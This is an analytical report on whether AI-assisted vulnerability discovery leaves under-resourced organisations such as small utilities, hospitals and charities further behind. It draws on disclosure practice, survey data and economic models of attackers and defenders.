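# Does AI vulnerability discovery widen the security gap between rich and poor organisations?

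## From discovered flaw to installed fix, and who cannot keep up

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program or its configuration that an attacker can use to get into a system or damage it. The flaw remains dangerous to an organisation until it installs a corrected version of the program or protects the system in some other way. Artificial intelligence has made finding flaws much faster, but installing the corrections still takes staff time, and some organisations have plenty of it while others have almost none.

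Suppose an AI model finds a flaw in a remote-access program that both a large bank and a town water utility run, and the program's maker publishes a fix. The bank has a team whose job is to install such fixes, and the team finishes within days. The utility has one technician, who also looks after the pumps, so the update waits. A month later, the bank is a little safer. Whether the utility is safer depends on whether attackers already knew of the flaw and whether any have since worked out how to use it, neither of which its staff can see. If attackers had been using the flaw for a year, the fix lets the utility close a hole it previously couldn't, even if it does so late. If no attacker knew of the flaw, the utility was safe in practice until the fix was published, and is less safe now until the technician installs it.

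AI models can now search large bodies of code for flaws that people missed and write working exploits, which are methods or programs that use a flaw to break into a system. In April, the SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation, issued an emergency briefing with the Cloud Security Alliance and other groups. In its announcement, SANS described exploit timelines as shrinking from "weeks to hours". The briefing's title refers to Mythos, a model that the AI company Anthropic first gave only to selected partners through Project Glasswing.

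### The life of a vulnerability

Several parties handle a flaw before anyone is protected from it. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, passes reports between the people who find flaws and the software makers. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists who takes part in each of six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

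The finder may be an academic, an engineer at a security company or, now, someone running an AI model over the code. Many finders are unpaid, but some employers fund the search, as Google does with Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in both Google's and other companies' software. Some vendors, meaning the companies or volunteer projects that make software and write its fixes, pay outsiders through bug bounties. HackerOne's *Your TL;DR Summary of The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* treats a bounty programme as a sign of a mature vendor, though HackerOne sells such programmes.

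People long disagreed about what the finder of a flaw should do next. *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes an older practice of direct disclosure, in which the finder and vendor negotiated in private, and a rival practice of full disclosure, in which the finder published everything, sometimes without warning the vendor. Most finders now follow coordinated disclosure. They report the flaw privately, often through an intermediary, and the vendor gets a fixed period to release a fix before the details are published.

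Google Project Zero (2019) gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw it reports. If a fix reaches users in that time, the team publishes the technical details 30 days after the fix, which leaves users a month to install it. If not, the team publishes at the deadline, or up to 14 days later if a fix is nearly ready. The rule is still in force. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* publicly lists flaws the team reported to Apple on 30 October 2026 with deadlines of 28 January 2027. Google's researchers had earlier let vendors set their own schedules, and many fixes took more than six months. Under the deadline, vendors fixed 95.5% of 2,131 flaws in time. Those vendors tend to be well-known companies with security staff, though, and a small maker of pump controllers might do much worse.

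The vendor writes and tests the fix at its own expense, but the operator, the organisation that runs the software, may still be unable to get it. Many products contain components from other makers. Willis (2025), also of Project Zero, describes an "upstream patch gap" in which the maker of a component has a fix but the firms that build products around it have yet to ship it. If the flawed program is inside the utility's pump controller, even a diligent technician at the utility must wait for the controller's maker to ship the fix.

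A published flaw usually gets an advisory and a CVE record, the public entry that gives it a standard identifier. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before a fix is available. A known flaw, or n-day, is public and usually has a fix, but it stays dangerous wherever nobody has installed that fix.

Attackers can also learn about a flaw from its fix, by comparing the old and new versions of the program. If the new version checks the length of an incoming message before copying it into memory, the old version presumably did not, and an attacker can start by sending it a message that is too long. The comparison works on source code and, with more effort, on the compiled program. Google Project Zero reports that attackers quickly recover the full details this way even when vendor and researcher try to withhold them, and it regards a public source-code fix as usually equivalent to disclosing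 the flaw. A vendor therefore cannot easily fix a flaw for its customers while keeping it secret from everyone else. Project Zero publishes the details soon after the fix partly because defenders seldom have the resources for equally deep analysis.

Older evidence suggests that publishing a flaw can greatly increase attacks on it. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) recounts a study by Bilge and Dumitraş of 18 flaws that attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. The sample is small and that figure is the extreme case, but an increase is to be expected, because the holder of a zero-day has reason to use it sparingly and anyone can use a known flaw.

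Project Zero does not think its own publications help attackers much. It argues that turning a report into a reliable attack takes substantial further work, and that anyone able to do that work could have found another flaw to use instead. AI undermines the first claim if exploits now take hours. The second may still hold, because an attacker whose model can build an exploit from a fix may also have a model that can find zero-days, in which case the fix helps them less than it used to. But a fix still narrows the search to a few changed lines, which should help attackers with weaker tools most.

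The next phase is deployment, when the fix is installed. In CERT/CC's table of roles, only the organisation that runs the software has tasks in this phase. It has to know that it runs the program, hear about the advisory, test the fix, find a time to restart the machine and check that everything works. With operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves, a restart may mean stopping the equipment. An operator that cannot install a fix can sometimes shield the system instead, for example by taking it off the internet, but this requires someone who understands the network. The operator bears the cost of wages and downtime, and has no say in how often fixes arrive.

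Outsiders can see very little of this step. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, of Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, gathered open records on 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. They found a disclosure date for 98% of the flaws, but dated evidence of a fix for only 15.7%. The dates on which each organisation installed the fixes are held privately by that organisation, so researchers have to measure patching times in some other way.

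Two delays determine how long an operator is in danger. Patch latency, *L*, is the time from the release of a fix to its installation. Time to exploit, *T*, is the time from public disclosure to the first known use by attackers, and it is negative for a zero-day. If the vendor discloses the flaw and releases the fix on the same day, then the exposure window, the time during which an exploit exists and the system is still open to it, is

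exposure window = max(0, *L* − *T*).

Suppose the bank takes 5 days to install a fix and the utility takes 60. If an exploit appears on day 30, the bank has no exposure and the utility has 30 days. If it appears on day 1, the bank has 4 days of exposure and the utility has 59. As exploits arrive sooner, only the utility's exposure grows at first. Once they arrive before day 5, each day earlier adds a day of exposure for both, and the gap stays at 55 days.

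The figures are invented, and the calculation holds patch latency (*L*) constant, which it probably isn't. Every organisation has a limited remediation capacity, the amount of fixing work it can complete in a given period. If AI discovery leads vendors to issue fixes faster than the utility's technician can install them, each new fix joins a longer queue and *L* grows. But some of those fixes will close holes that attackers would otherwise have found themselves, a benefit that the formula for a single flaw leaves out.

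### The cyber poverty line

Organisations like the water utility fall below what the security industry calls the cyber poverty line, originally the security poverty line. This is the level of money, expertise, capability and influence below which an organisation cannot reach adequate security. Wendy Nather coined the phrase while working at the analyst firm 451 Research. Cisco, Nather's later employer, lists two 451 reports on the subject, *Living Below the Security Poverty Line* (2011) and *The Real Cost of Security* (2013). In 2013 Nather also gave an RSA Conference talk, *Living Below the Security Poverty Line*, with Andy Ellis, chief security officer of the internet company Akamai, on "coping mechanisms" for such organisations. The talk reached a wider audience, which may be why Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, dates the term to that year.

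Before joining 451 Research, Nather ran security for the Texas Education Agency, and told Decipher's *Q&A* that the job began with "a literal budget of zero, and no people". In Digital Guardian's *Survey Finds Yawning Gap Between Security Haves, Have-Nots*, Nather's idea was mainly about money. Some organisations could not afford "an effective level of security", because an organisation without an IT budget has no IT staff, or only those it can borrow or rent. Nather's later accounts list four shortages, as does *Buying down risk* (Herr, Morgus and colleagues, 2022), written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank.

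Money is the obvious constraint. Nather's example in TechSmart (2022) is a retailer with a small profit margin that cannot spend as much as a larger company on tools and people. Organisations also need expertise, which means knowing what they need and being able to run it. Nather includes having enough experience to respond to the unexpected. A utility short of expertise may receive an advisory and have nobody who can tell whether it applies to the pumps.

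Capability is harder to define, but an organisation lacks it when it knows what to do and its circumstances make that hard to do. Hotels avoid login checks that might annoy guests, and hospitals will drop access controls if a life depends on it. An organisation that does not run its own network cannot install a firewall on it. Finally, influence is the power to make suppliers do the right thing. A multinational can press a vendor for a quicker fix or threaten to buy elsewhere, while a small utility mostly has to accept what the vendor provides.

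Herr and colleagues doubt that money or free expertise is enough, because either may leave an organisation with badly designed technology, poor market incentives and unhelpful attitudes to security. Moving to newer systems can be too complex to manage even with assured funds, and larger firms keep hiring away the best security staff. For public bodies, careful use of taxpayers' money also suggests running equipment until it fails, whereas security depends on constant updating. Nather similarly argues that a scanner that lists an organisation's vulnerabilities is not much help if the organisation cannot get changes made. This point matters more now than when Nather made it, because AI discovery is, for an operator, largely a much better scanner.

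Money still matters a lot. Aspen Digital, writing about rural America, says security tools cost three to five times more per person in small communities. It also criticises federal grants that reimburse towns only after they have paid, because towns without spare cash cannot use them. Over time, money also helps organisations attract expertise through higher salaries and get vendors' attention through bigger orders. Herr and colleagues establish only that a grant may fail if nobody can spend it well, and that expert advice may fail if the organisation is in no position to act on it.

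The line does not simply separate small organisations from large ones. Herr and colleagues cite a 2019 US Senate report that found eight entire federal agencies systemically and catastrophically underinvesting in security. When Cisco asked organisations whether they could afford all of the minimum security they needed, 19% of those with 250 to 999 employees said yes, as did 18% of those with more than 10,000, but only 7% of those with 1,000 to 9,999. These are self-assessments, and Nather wondered whether the smaller firms thought they needed less security because they felt less of a target. The size bands also exclude organisations as small as a utility with a handful of staff. Even so, the results make it hard to use headcount as a stand-in for the line.

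Nobody has agreed on where the cyber poverty line lies, whereas an income poverty line is a specific sum of money. Aspen Digital calls it a "measurable threshold" but gives no number, and TechSmart's account of Nather's views says there is no clear way to determine how much an organisation must spend. Herr and colleagues recommended that NIST, the US standards agency, develop a minimum viable level of security for organisations of different sizes and roles, which would have been a first step towards defining the line.

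Estimates of how many organisations fall below the cybersecurity poverty line use varied tests, and the choice of test can change the answer completely. In *The Cybersecurity Poverty Line*, Levy argues that organisations below the line lack strategic capability, and uses the presence of a chief information security officer as a rough proxy. By Levy's count, fewer than 35,000 of the world's 359 million businesses employ one, so almost every business falls below the line on that test. Levy also accepts, however, that some manufacturers with 200 employees are above the line. Levy runs Sophos, which sells security to organisations without such an officer.

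The line also moves, because whether security is adequate depends on what attackers can do at the time. An organisation that reliably installs fixes within two weeks was in decent shape when exploits took a month to appear, but it may no longer be adequately secure if they appear in a day. AI could therefore push organisations below the line even if nothing changes inside them.

### What it would mean for the gap to widen

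A typical organisation above the cyber poverty line has some chance, *a*, of suffering a break-in in a given year, and a typical organisation below the line has some chance, *b*. The security gap between them can mean the absolute difference, *b* − *a*, in percentage points, or the ratio, *b* / *a*. People who say that AI will widen the gap could mean either, and the two can move in opposite directions. Whether organisations below the line end up worse off than before depends only on *b*.

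Some invented figures show how far apart the answers can be.

| Situation | Risk above the line | Risk below the line | Absolute gap | Ratio | Organisations below the line are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 10% | 8 points | 5 | – |
| Fixes help everyone, the well-staffed most | 0.5% | 6% | 5.5 points | 12 | better off |
| Fixes help only the well-staffed | 1% | 10% | 9 points | 10 | no better or worse off |
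| Faster attacks hurt everyone | 4% | 14% | 10 points | 3.5 | worse off |

When fixes help everyone, the ratio more than doubles, which someone concerned with inequality might call a widening gap, even though the water utility is much safer than before. When faster attacks hurt everyone, the ratio falls, but organisations below the line are in more danger than before, and their risk has risen by more percentage points than that of the rest. The ratio alone is therefore a poor guide to whether AI discovery is good or bad for the utility.

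Levy's hopeful view is that AI is an equaliser, because a manufacturer with no security team can now have automated detection and response. The gloomy view is that organisations mature enough to use AI well pull ahead, while attackers get faster against everyone else. The manufacturer could fall behind those organisations and still be safer than last year, but faster attackers threaten its absolute safety.

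The two risks are also connected. Herr and colleagues recall how attackers got into the retailer Target through a small heating and air-conditioning contractor and stole the card details of millions of customers. Jisc, which provides networks and technology services to British universities and colleges, reports Nather's argument that insecurity below the line should concern those above it at least as much, because even an organisation with excellent security can be harmed through software or services it did not know it depended on. If the bank relies on the utility, or on a supplier they share, some of the utility's risk is also the bank's. A rise in *b* can therefore raise *a*, which might narrow the ratio while making everyone less safe.

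Even when two organisations are equally likely to be compromised, the harm can also be greater at one than the other. Aspen Digital notes that when attackers shut down a rural hospital or water system, the people it serves often have no alternative.

Because the line moves, comparing group averages can also mislead. Suppose exploits speed up and some fairly well-run organisations drop below the line. They lower the average risk of the group they join, because they are better protected than its existing members, and their departure can also lower the average risk of the group they leave. Both averages could then improve in a year when no organisation became safer. To avoid this, a comparison has to follow the same organisations before and after.

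## Surveys and inspections of under-resourced organisations

Each year, the British government surveys businesses and charities about which security measures they have in place. One measure on the list, "a policy to apply software security updates within 14 days", is a rough indicator of patch latency. In the newest edition, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), 34% of businesses and 20% of charities said they had such a policy. The department's contractor, Ipsos, interviewed a random sample of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone. The figure for businesses had changed little from 32% a year earlier. The interviews ended months before the April 2026 briefing on AI-built exploits, so the results show how ready organisations were before it.

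### Who does the work in a small firm

DSIT's results differ a great deal by size.

| Share of organisations that | Micro (1–9 staff) | Small (10–49) | Medium (50–249) | Large (250+) | Charities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| have a 14-day update policy | – | – | 56% | 73% | 20% |
| use an outside security provider | 44% | 64% | 70% | 42% | 25% |
| trained staff in the past year | 14% | 33% | 54% | 84% | 17% |
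| reviewed the risks from direct suppliers | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% | 9% |
| noticed a breach or attack in the past year | 42% | 46% | 65% | 69% | 28% |

Firms with fewer than 50 staff make up 97% of the weighted business sample, so the overall rate of 34% implies that about a third of them have an update policy. Among large firms, more than a quarter did not report having one.

Interviewers asked to speak to the senior person with most responsibility for cyber security. In micro businesses that person was usually the chief executive, the owner or another senior manager, and only 3% put forward someone in an IT role. In small businesses it was most often the office manager. The person who took the call may not be the one who installs updates, but a firm with an IT department would probably have passed the call to it.

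Many of these firms pay a contractor to look after their security. One medium-sized construction company told DSIT that its contractor now finds and fixes vulnerabilities, which most office managers could not do themselves. But a contractor's clients share its capacity to fix vulnerabilities. If vendors start issuing fixes twice as fast, all of those clients may have to wait for the contractor to install them.

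Ipsos also held 44 longer interviews, in which some people described obstacles that had little to do with staffing. A large manufacturer said its machines depended on old software that would fail Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate that requires prompt updates. More staff wouldn't solve that problem. A medium-sized retailer or wholesaler bought a new customer database after pointing out that it did not support two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. The firm either had too little influence over its supplier or didn't care enough about the missing feature to refuse the purchase.

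Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, read the previous year's results mainly as evidence that weak security is a choice. They suggest that managers at "trailing-edge organizations" expect that an attack either won't happen or will cost them little, and spend accordingly. DSIT's newer results give this some support. Among businesses without cyber insurance, 34% said it was not a budget priority and only 19% said it was too expensive. Of the businesses that had come across government security guidance, 46% had done nothing in response. However, 72% of businesses called security a high priority for senior management, although in small firms the person answering is often the senior manager.

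The difference matters because a firm that could install fixes promptly but doesn't bother is not really below the cyber poverty line. It might start installing them promptly after a year of serious attacks, but a firm with nobody to do the work would still be unable to.

### A policy is not an installed patch

A respondent who says yes to the update question may have a written policy that nobody follows. The question also doesn't specify which machines the policy must cover, so a manufacturer could say yes because it has a strict rule for office laptops, even if it hasn't updated the machines on its production line for ten years.

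A "no" answer can also be misleading. A shop with no policy may have laptops that update themselves overnight, and so install fixes sooner than a large company that tests each one first. Or the shop's contractor may have a policy the owner doesn't know about. It is therefore unclear whether 34% is too high or too low as an estimate of the share of firms that patch within two weeks.

People without security training may not know the state of their own systems. Interviewers asked for the person most responsible for cyber security, yet respondents at 22% of businesses did not know whether they had cyber insurance. Whether every machine is up to date is a much harder question. Across all businesses, 29% kept a written list of their most critical data, systems or assets, compared with 70% of large ones. Without a list of this kind, a manager can't tell whether a security advisory applies to their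 organisation.

The same problem affects the last row of the table, so the survey is much better evidence about capacity than about risk. DSIT warns that it can count only what organisations identified and were willing to report, and large firms have more people and tools to notice an intrusion. Their higher figure therefore doesn't show that they are in more danger than micro businesses, or that the security gap runs the other way. Some of the difference may be real, because phishing, or fraudulent email, is by far the most common attack and a large firm has more inboxes.

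Only 7% of the businesses and 13% of the charities that Ipsos tried to reach took part, according to DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*. Adjusted for unusable and ineligible contacts, the response rates are 13% and 27%, down from 27% and 45% in the 2020 survey. DSIT notes that a low response rate alone does not prove bias. But if firms too busy for a 24-minute interview are also too busy to install updates, the published figures make security look better than it is.

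### Self-rated resilience around the world

The usual source for comparisons between sectors and countries is an annual survey of executives. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) draws on 804 responses from 92 countries, collected between 25 August and 1 October 2025. In the survey, 37% of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) had insufficient resilience, compared with 23% of public-sector organisations and 11% of private-sector ones. Small organisations in the survey were also twice as likely as large ones to have insufficient resilience.

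Skills were a large part of the difference. A lack of expertise was a problem for 46% of small organisations and 29% of large ones. Among respondents who rated their resilience as insufficient, 85% said they were missing critical skills and people, compared with 22% of those who considered themselves highly resilient. This link may be partly circular, since an executive short of specialists will probably rate the organisation's resilience lower for that reason.

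"Small" here means revenue of up to $250 million a year, so a town utility is in the same category as companies hundreds of times its size. The sample also leans towards organisations with security departments. It includes 316 chief information security officers, and Levy treated having one as a sign of being above the line. Respondents were often rating their own work. I expect all this to make the gap look smaller than it is.

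### Water utilities

Federal inspectors have visited some American water systems, which provides better evidence than a questionnaire. The law requires systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, write an emergency plan and revise both every five years. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Enforcement Alert* (2024) reported that over 70% of the systems inspected since September 2023 violated these basic requirements.

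Legis1 (2026), summarising Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026), describes the violations as breaches of "basic cybersecurity assessment requirements", but those EPA reported were mostly missing sections in risk assessments and emergency plans, which also cover physical threats. A violation therefore doesn't show whether a utility installs its updates promptly. EPA's alert also doesn't give the number of inspections or explain how inspectors chose the systems. If they went first to the ones that worried them, the 70% figure is too high for the sector as a whole.

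The inspectors' on-site observations are more informative, though EPA gives no numbers for them. Some utilities had never changed the default passwords on their equipment. Others had a single login for all staff, or had left former employees with access. An attacker who can log in with a default password doesn't need a software flaw, so AI vulnerability discovery does little to help or harm these utilities until they fix their passwords.

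Exposure to the internet is a similar problem. In July 2026, attackers reached internet-facing devices at water utilities in at least seven states and changed their addresses and passwords, and the utilities could no longer monitor and control equipment. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that CISA, the US cyber security agency, observed malicious activity against more than 100 exposed systems that month, most often controllers connected directly to a cellular modem. CISA said none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. Such a modem presumably saves a technician the drive to a remote pumping station, so the exposure may result from having too few staff.

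EPA's figures don't cover who installs a utility's updates or what the work costs, but some of the obstacles come from the equipment. After a controller's maker releases a fix, a technician may need a period of low demand, or a second pump, before installing it. If a contractor set up the controller and modem, the technician may not have the password needed to change them.

Utilities also say they are short of money. The American Water Works Association (AWWA, 2026) told Congress after the July attacks that the sector was "historically under-resourced" compared with other critical infrastructure. It was asking for federal support at the time, but the sums on offer do look small. EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative* records $9 million made available in fiscal 2025 through a programme for midsize and large drinking water systems. The programme covers natural hazards and extreme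 weather as well as cyber threats and, judging by its title, excludes small systems.

Inspections also reach few of them. In the same year, EPA carried out 179 checks that covered risk and emergency planning, while the US has about 50,000 community water systems. Systems serving 3,300 people or fewer are exempt from the planning duty. The GAO, the US government's audit office, counts close to 170,000 systems when it includes wastewater, and notes that EPA has identified significant limits to its legal authority. In 2025, EPA found vulnerabilities at 277 systems and worked with them on fixes such as stricter access controls (EPA, 2026), but this doesn't provide a vulnerability rate for the sector.

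Large utilities have security vulnerabilities too. Legis1 reports 97 water systems with critical or high-risk vulnerabilities that together serve about 26.6 million users. That is an average of roughly 274,000 users each, far more than a small town has. A few very large systems may account for much of the total, but the average is another reason not to use an organisation's size to judge whether it falls below the cyber poverty line.

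### Hospitals

National surveys are less useful for hospitals. DSIT's survey excludes public bodies other than schools, colleges and universities, so it doesn't cover National Health Service hospitals. Hospitals are spread across the World Economic Forum's three sectors, since a hospital may be public, private or run by a charity.

Aspen Digital, writing about rural communities in general, says security specialists rarely move to small towns and rural security jobs take 70% longer to fill than other IT jobs, though it gives no source for that figure. If the figure is even roughly right, updates in a rural hospital will usually fall to general IT staff or a contractor with many other duties. New equipment is also hard to afford. One small British health and social care business told DSIT that, with the economy as it was, it couldn't simply find £18,000 for new computers.

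Medical devices are harder to update than office computers because the manufacturer generally controls the software inside a scanner or an infusion pump. Hospital staff have to wait for the manufacturer to release or approve a fix. They then have to take the device out of use, which is much harder in a hospital with one scanner than in a hospital with four.

A manufacturer may also have stopped supporting the model, in which case no fix will ever come and patch latency in the exposure formula is infinite. Once an exploit exists, the hospital remains exposed until it disconnects the device from the network, shields it or replaces it. Finding a new flaw in such a device does almost no good unless the hospital acts on the warning. A large hospital can put its old scanners on a separate, closely watched network, but a small one may have nobody who knows how.

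### Charities and NGOs

Most of the charities in DSIT's survey are very small. About three-quarters of the weighted sample have an annual income below £100,000, which would leave little for the charity's work after paying one security specialist. In 35% of charities, a trustee, usually a volunteer, was responsible for cyber security. Only a quarter had an outside security provider, about half the rate for businesses, though some of those interviewed relied on consultants who worked for free.

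Device ownership also makes patching harder. Only 35% of charities allow access solely from devices they own, compared with 66% of businesses. At other charities, a volunteer may be reading case files on a family laptop that the charity has no right to update and perhaps doesn't know about. Hiring a technician would not solve this, but moving the files to an online service might, because the provider would then patch the servers.

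Small charities also appear to be becoming less attentive to security. Among those with incomes below £100,000, the share calling security a high priority fell from 64% to 53% in a year, and the share seeking outside advice fell from 32% to 21%. Both falls are statistically significant, though the groups are small. Charities with incomes above £500,000 look more like medium-sized businesses, and 44% of them reported controls in all five areas that Cyber Essentials covers, compared with 13% of charities overall.

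International NGOs may differ from British charities, and the World Economic Forum's 37% is the broader figure. The Forum thanks the CyberPeace Institute, whose volunteers help NGOs with security, for contributing to its survey. If some of the NGOs came to the survey through the institute, they may already have looked for help, and could be more worried or better protected than the average NGO.

### Counting organisations below the line

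People often cite two figures in place of evidence like this. Herr and colleagues write that 36% of small and medium-sized firms in a British survey by Duo Security considered themselves below the cyber poverty line in 2019. They also write that Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare company, found in 2017 that up to 75% of the healthcare industry was below it.

As reported, Duo's figure counts firms that placed themselves below a line that has no agreed threshold. Two firms with the same staff and budget could answer differently, and the one that understood its problems better might be more likely to place itself below the line. Duo also sells security products. The Kaiser Permanente figure is an upper bound, so the true share could be much lower, and "the healthcare industry" could mean hospitals alone or include every dentist's office in the country.

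Other tests give very different results. On the World Economic Forum's self-ratings, 11% of private organisations fall short. In Britain, 76% of businesses and 87% of charities lack controls in at least one of the five Cyber Essentials areas, as do 30% of large businesses. Because the results vary so much between tests, neither 36% nor 75% is much use for judging whether AI is causing more organisations to fall short. That would require repeating the same test every year. DSIT's update question is close to such a test, despite its faults.

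### Do 60% of attacked small firms close?

Herr and colleagues also repeat the claim that 60% of small and medium-sized firms hit by a cyberattack go out of business within six months. If this were true, break-ins would be so much more harmful to small firms that even a slight rise in their risk would matter a great deal.

People usually attribute the figure to the National Cyber Security Alliance, an American non-profit. The Alliance has disowned it, calling it a third party's statistic from 2011 whose original source it cannot verify. The figure had appeared in an old infographic on the Alliance's website, which may be how the attribution began. Nextgov (2017), a government technology news site, searched exhaustively and found no study behind the claim. By then, members of both houses of Congress had put the figure in bills and senior officials had used it in testimony.

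Despite the correction, MSP Success' *The phony 60% cyberattack statistic refuses to die* (2026) found the figure still in use this year on the websites of managed service providers, the contractors that run IT for small firms and have an obvious reason to frighten them. Rankiteo's *Knights of Old* reports an August talk at the BSides Las Vegas conference in which the security researcher Adrian Sanabria said of such figures, "They made it up". Some versions of the statistic put the figure as high as 94%.

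DSIT's survey makes the broad version of the claim very hard to believe. The median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach or attack at £0, and the 95th percentile was £4,000. Firms that had closed could not answer the survey, so these figures leave out the worst cases. But about 612,000 British businesses noticed a breach or attack in the year and stayed open. If they were the 40% that survived, roughly 918,000 others would have closed, out of the total of about 1.4 million businesses that DSIT's percentages imply.

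The claim may have been meant to cover only serious attacks, not every fraudulent email. Ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, affected 1% of businesses in the survey. The same calculation for ransomware gives about 21,000 closures, which is not absurd, so the survey can't rule out a narrower claim. A low median is also consistent with some very large losses. The World Economic Forum cites British government research that puts the average cost of a significant attack at nearly £195,000, which could easily put a small firm out of business.

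The closest available figure for how many firms close after an attack is a projection. BetaNews' *1 in 5 SMBs could be put out of business* reports research by VikingCloud, a security company, in which a successful attack would force nearly one in five small and medium-sized firms to close. In the same research, an attack costing less than $10,000 would close nearly a third of them. It is hard to see why the second figure would be higher than the first. Both are forecasts, not counts of firms that closed. To measure the real closure rate, researchers would have to start with a list of attacked firms and check which ones were still trading six months later.

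## Economic models of who is attacked and who falls behind

Surveys show which organisations were short of staff before AI-built exploits arrived, but not how those exploits will affect them. Researchers have mostly used models to study that question. Some cover whether attackers will target a small organisation at all, and others cover whether its staff can keep up with new fixes or how long each flaw leaves it open to attack. Most of the numbers in the worked examples are invented, so the direction of each result matters more than its size.

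### When an attack pays

An attacker who wants money has to decide which targets are worth the effort. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, brings in *V* and costs *C*, it pays on average when

*p* × *V* > *C*.

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) analyses what happens when an attacker can't tell in advance which targets are viable, meaning profitable to attack. The attacker loses money on every attempt against a target that isn't viable. Rich targets are not necessarily viable, because an attacker who steals the password to a full bank account gains nothing if they can't get the money out.

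Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of getting $20,000 out of a small firm. An attempt is worth $1,000 on average, so the attacker skips the firm if attempts cost $3,000 and attacks it if they cost $300. A large company is better defended, so the chance of success is only 1%, but the attacker could take $2 million. That attempt is worth $20,000 on average, so the attacker makes it at either cost. If the cost of an attempt falls from $3,000 to $300, the small firm therefore joins the large company as a target, even though it has done nothing differently.

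Murphy and Stone think many of their trailing-edge organisations have been in the small firm's position. Attacks needed skilled people at almost every step, vulnerable firms far outnumbered those people, and the risk of arrest deterred some of them. Murphy and Stone expect AI to run much of an attack unattended and to coach attackers who have little training. They also expect it to remove the habits and reused code that help investigators trace an attack, which would also lower *C*, because *C* includes the risk of prison.

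Herley's model gives some idea of how many more organisations attackers would try if each attempt cost less. The attacker ranks targets by how promising they look and works down the list until the failures cost more than the successes bring in. In one of Herley's examples, one target in 100 is viable, and a success brings a net gain of nine times the cost of a failure. An attacker who is fairly good at ranking targets should then attack 1.6% of everyone, which includes 34% of the viable targets. If the cost of an attempt falls to a tenth and the payoff stays the same, Herley's curve implies attacking about 19% of everyone, including 82% of the viable targets. Nearly all the additional attempts fail, but the organisations attacked still have to deal with them. When attempts cost nothing, the attacker might as well try everyone, which is roughly how spam works.

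The same curve can also help defenders. In Herley's model, making viable targets ten times rarer while changing nothing else cuts the number of victims about 24-fold, because the attacker has to go through more failed attacks to find each one. A weak firm is therefore safer if most firms around it are strong. It loses some of that protection if attackers can see that it is weak. A utility whose pump controller accepts connections from anyone on the internet is easy to find, and Murphy and Stone expect AI to help attackers pick out systems that run outdated software.

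Breaking in is only part of the work, though, and Herley gives good reasons to doubt that the rest will become cheap as quickly. Criminals can steal millions of passwords, but to empty the accounts they have to recruit and manage people to move the money. Suppose the 5% chance consists of a one-in-four chance of getting in, followed by a one-in-five chance that the victim pays. If each break-in takes $3,000 of human work to find out what the firm can't do without and to negotiate, the average cost of an attempt rises by $750, from $300 to $1,050, and the attempt is no longer worth making.

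This is the most serious objection to the attack-cost model, but it applies mainly to work done before the attacker knows who will pay. Costs that arise only after a payment, such as laundering, would protect the small firm on their own only if they exceeded $14,000 of the $20,000. AI may also take over some of the earlier work. Murphy and Stone expect it to pick out the most valuable stolen data, and cite a security company's demonstration in which an AI system copied data out of a network far faster than attackers did before AI.

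Herley also points out that rival attackers cut each other's returns. This competition limits attackers' earnings more than it limits the harm to victims. If new attackers keep joining until the average attempt only breaks even, more of them will join when attempts cost less.

Cheaper flaw-finding also affects only one way of breaking in. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) argue in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that attackers switch between known flaws, stolen passwords, fraudulent email and other routes, so cheaper discovery doesn't directly make them more capable. They cite Verizon's 2025 figures, in which 20% of breaches began with an exploited flaw and 22% with misused login details. What matters for a particular target is the cost of the cheapest route, which is already close to zero at a utility with default passwords.

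The formula also applies poorly to attackers who don't want money. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which the US government attributed to North Korea, caused more than $4 billion in losses, but victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom, according to Murphy and Stone. A hostile government may value disrupting a town's water supply far more than any ransom the town could pay.

### Why investment on both sides may not help everyone

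Attackers may gain from AI at first and lose later, as the flaws run out. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled a race to find flaws in a system that contains *N* of them. The attacker finds *A* flaws and the defender finds *D*, each at random. Any flaw the defender finds counts as closed, so the attacker is left on average with

*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

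usable flaws. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 to use, because the two sides rarely find the same ones. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. At 90 each the number is back down to 9, and at 100 each it is zero. Extra investment on both sides therefore favours attackers at low levels and defenders at high ones.

Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that nobody introduces new flaws during the race, that each side's findings grow in proportion to its effort, and that each side's findings are independent of the other's. The pattern held when they allowed for overlapping discoveries and diminishing returns. New flaws are more of a problem, because in the long run defenders win only if they can find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

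Murphy and Stone object that many organisations never invest. If the defender keeps finding 10 flaws while the attacker goes from finding 10 to finding 90, the number of flaws the attacker can use rises from 9 to 81. This is consistent with Garfinkel and Dafoe's result, which is about investment that rises on both sides, but it means the optimistic half of that result doesn't apply to a firm that fails to increase its investment.

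A firm that starts investing after an attack may also take years to catch up. Murphy and Stone describe how Equifax, the credit reporting company, had spent two years on a plan to modernise its security but still had not met several of its main objectives when attackers broke in during 2017. Its staff had installed a critical update within days of the warning but missed one old application, and the attackers took records on about 148 million Americans. If many firms try to catch up at once, they will compete for the same few specialists.

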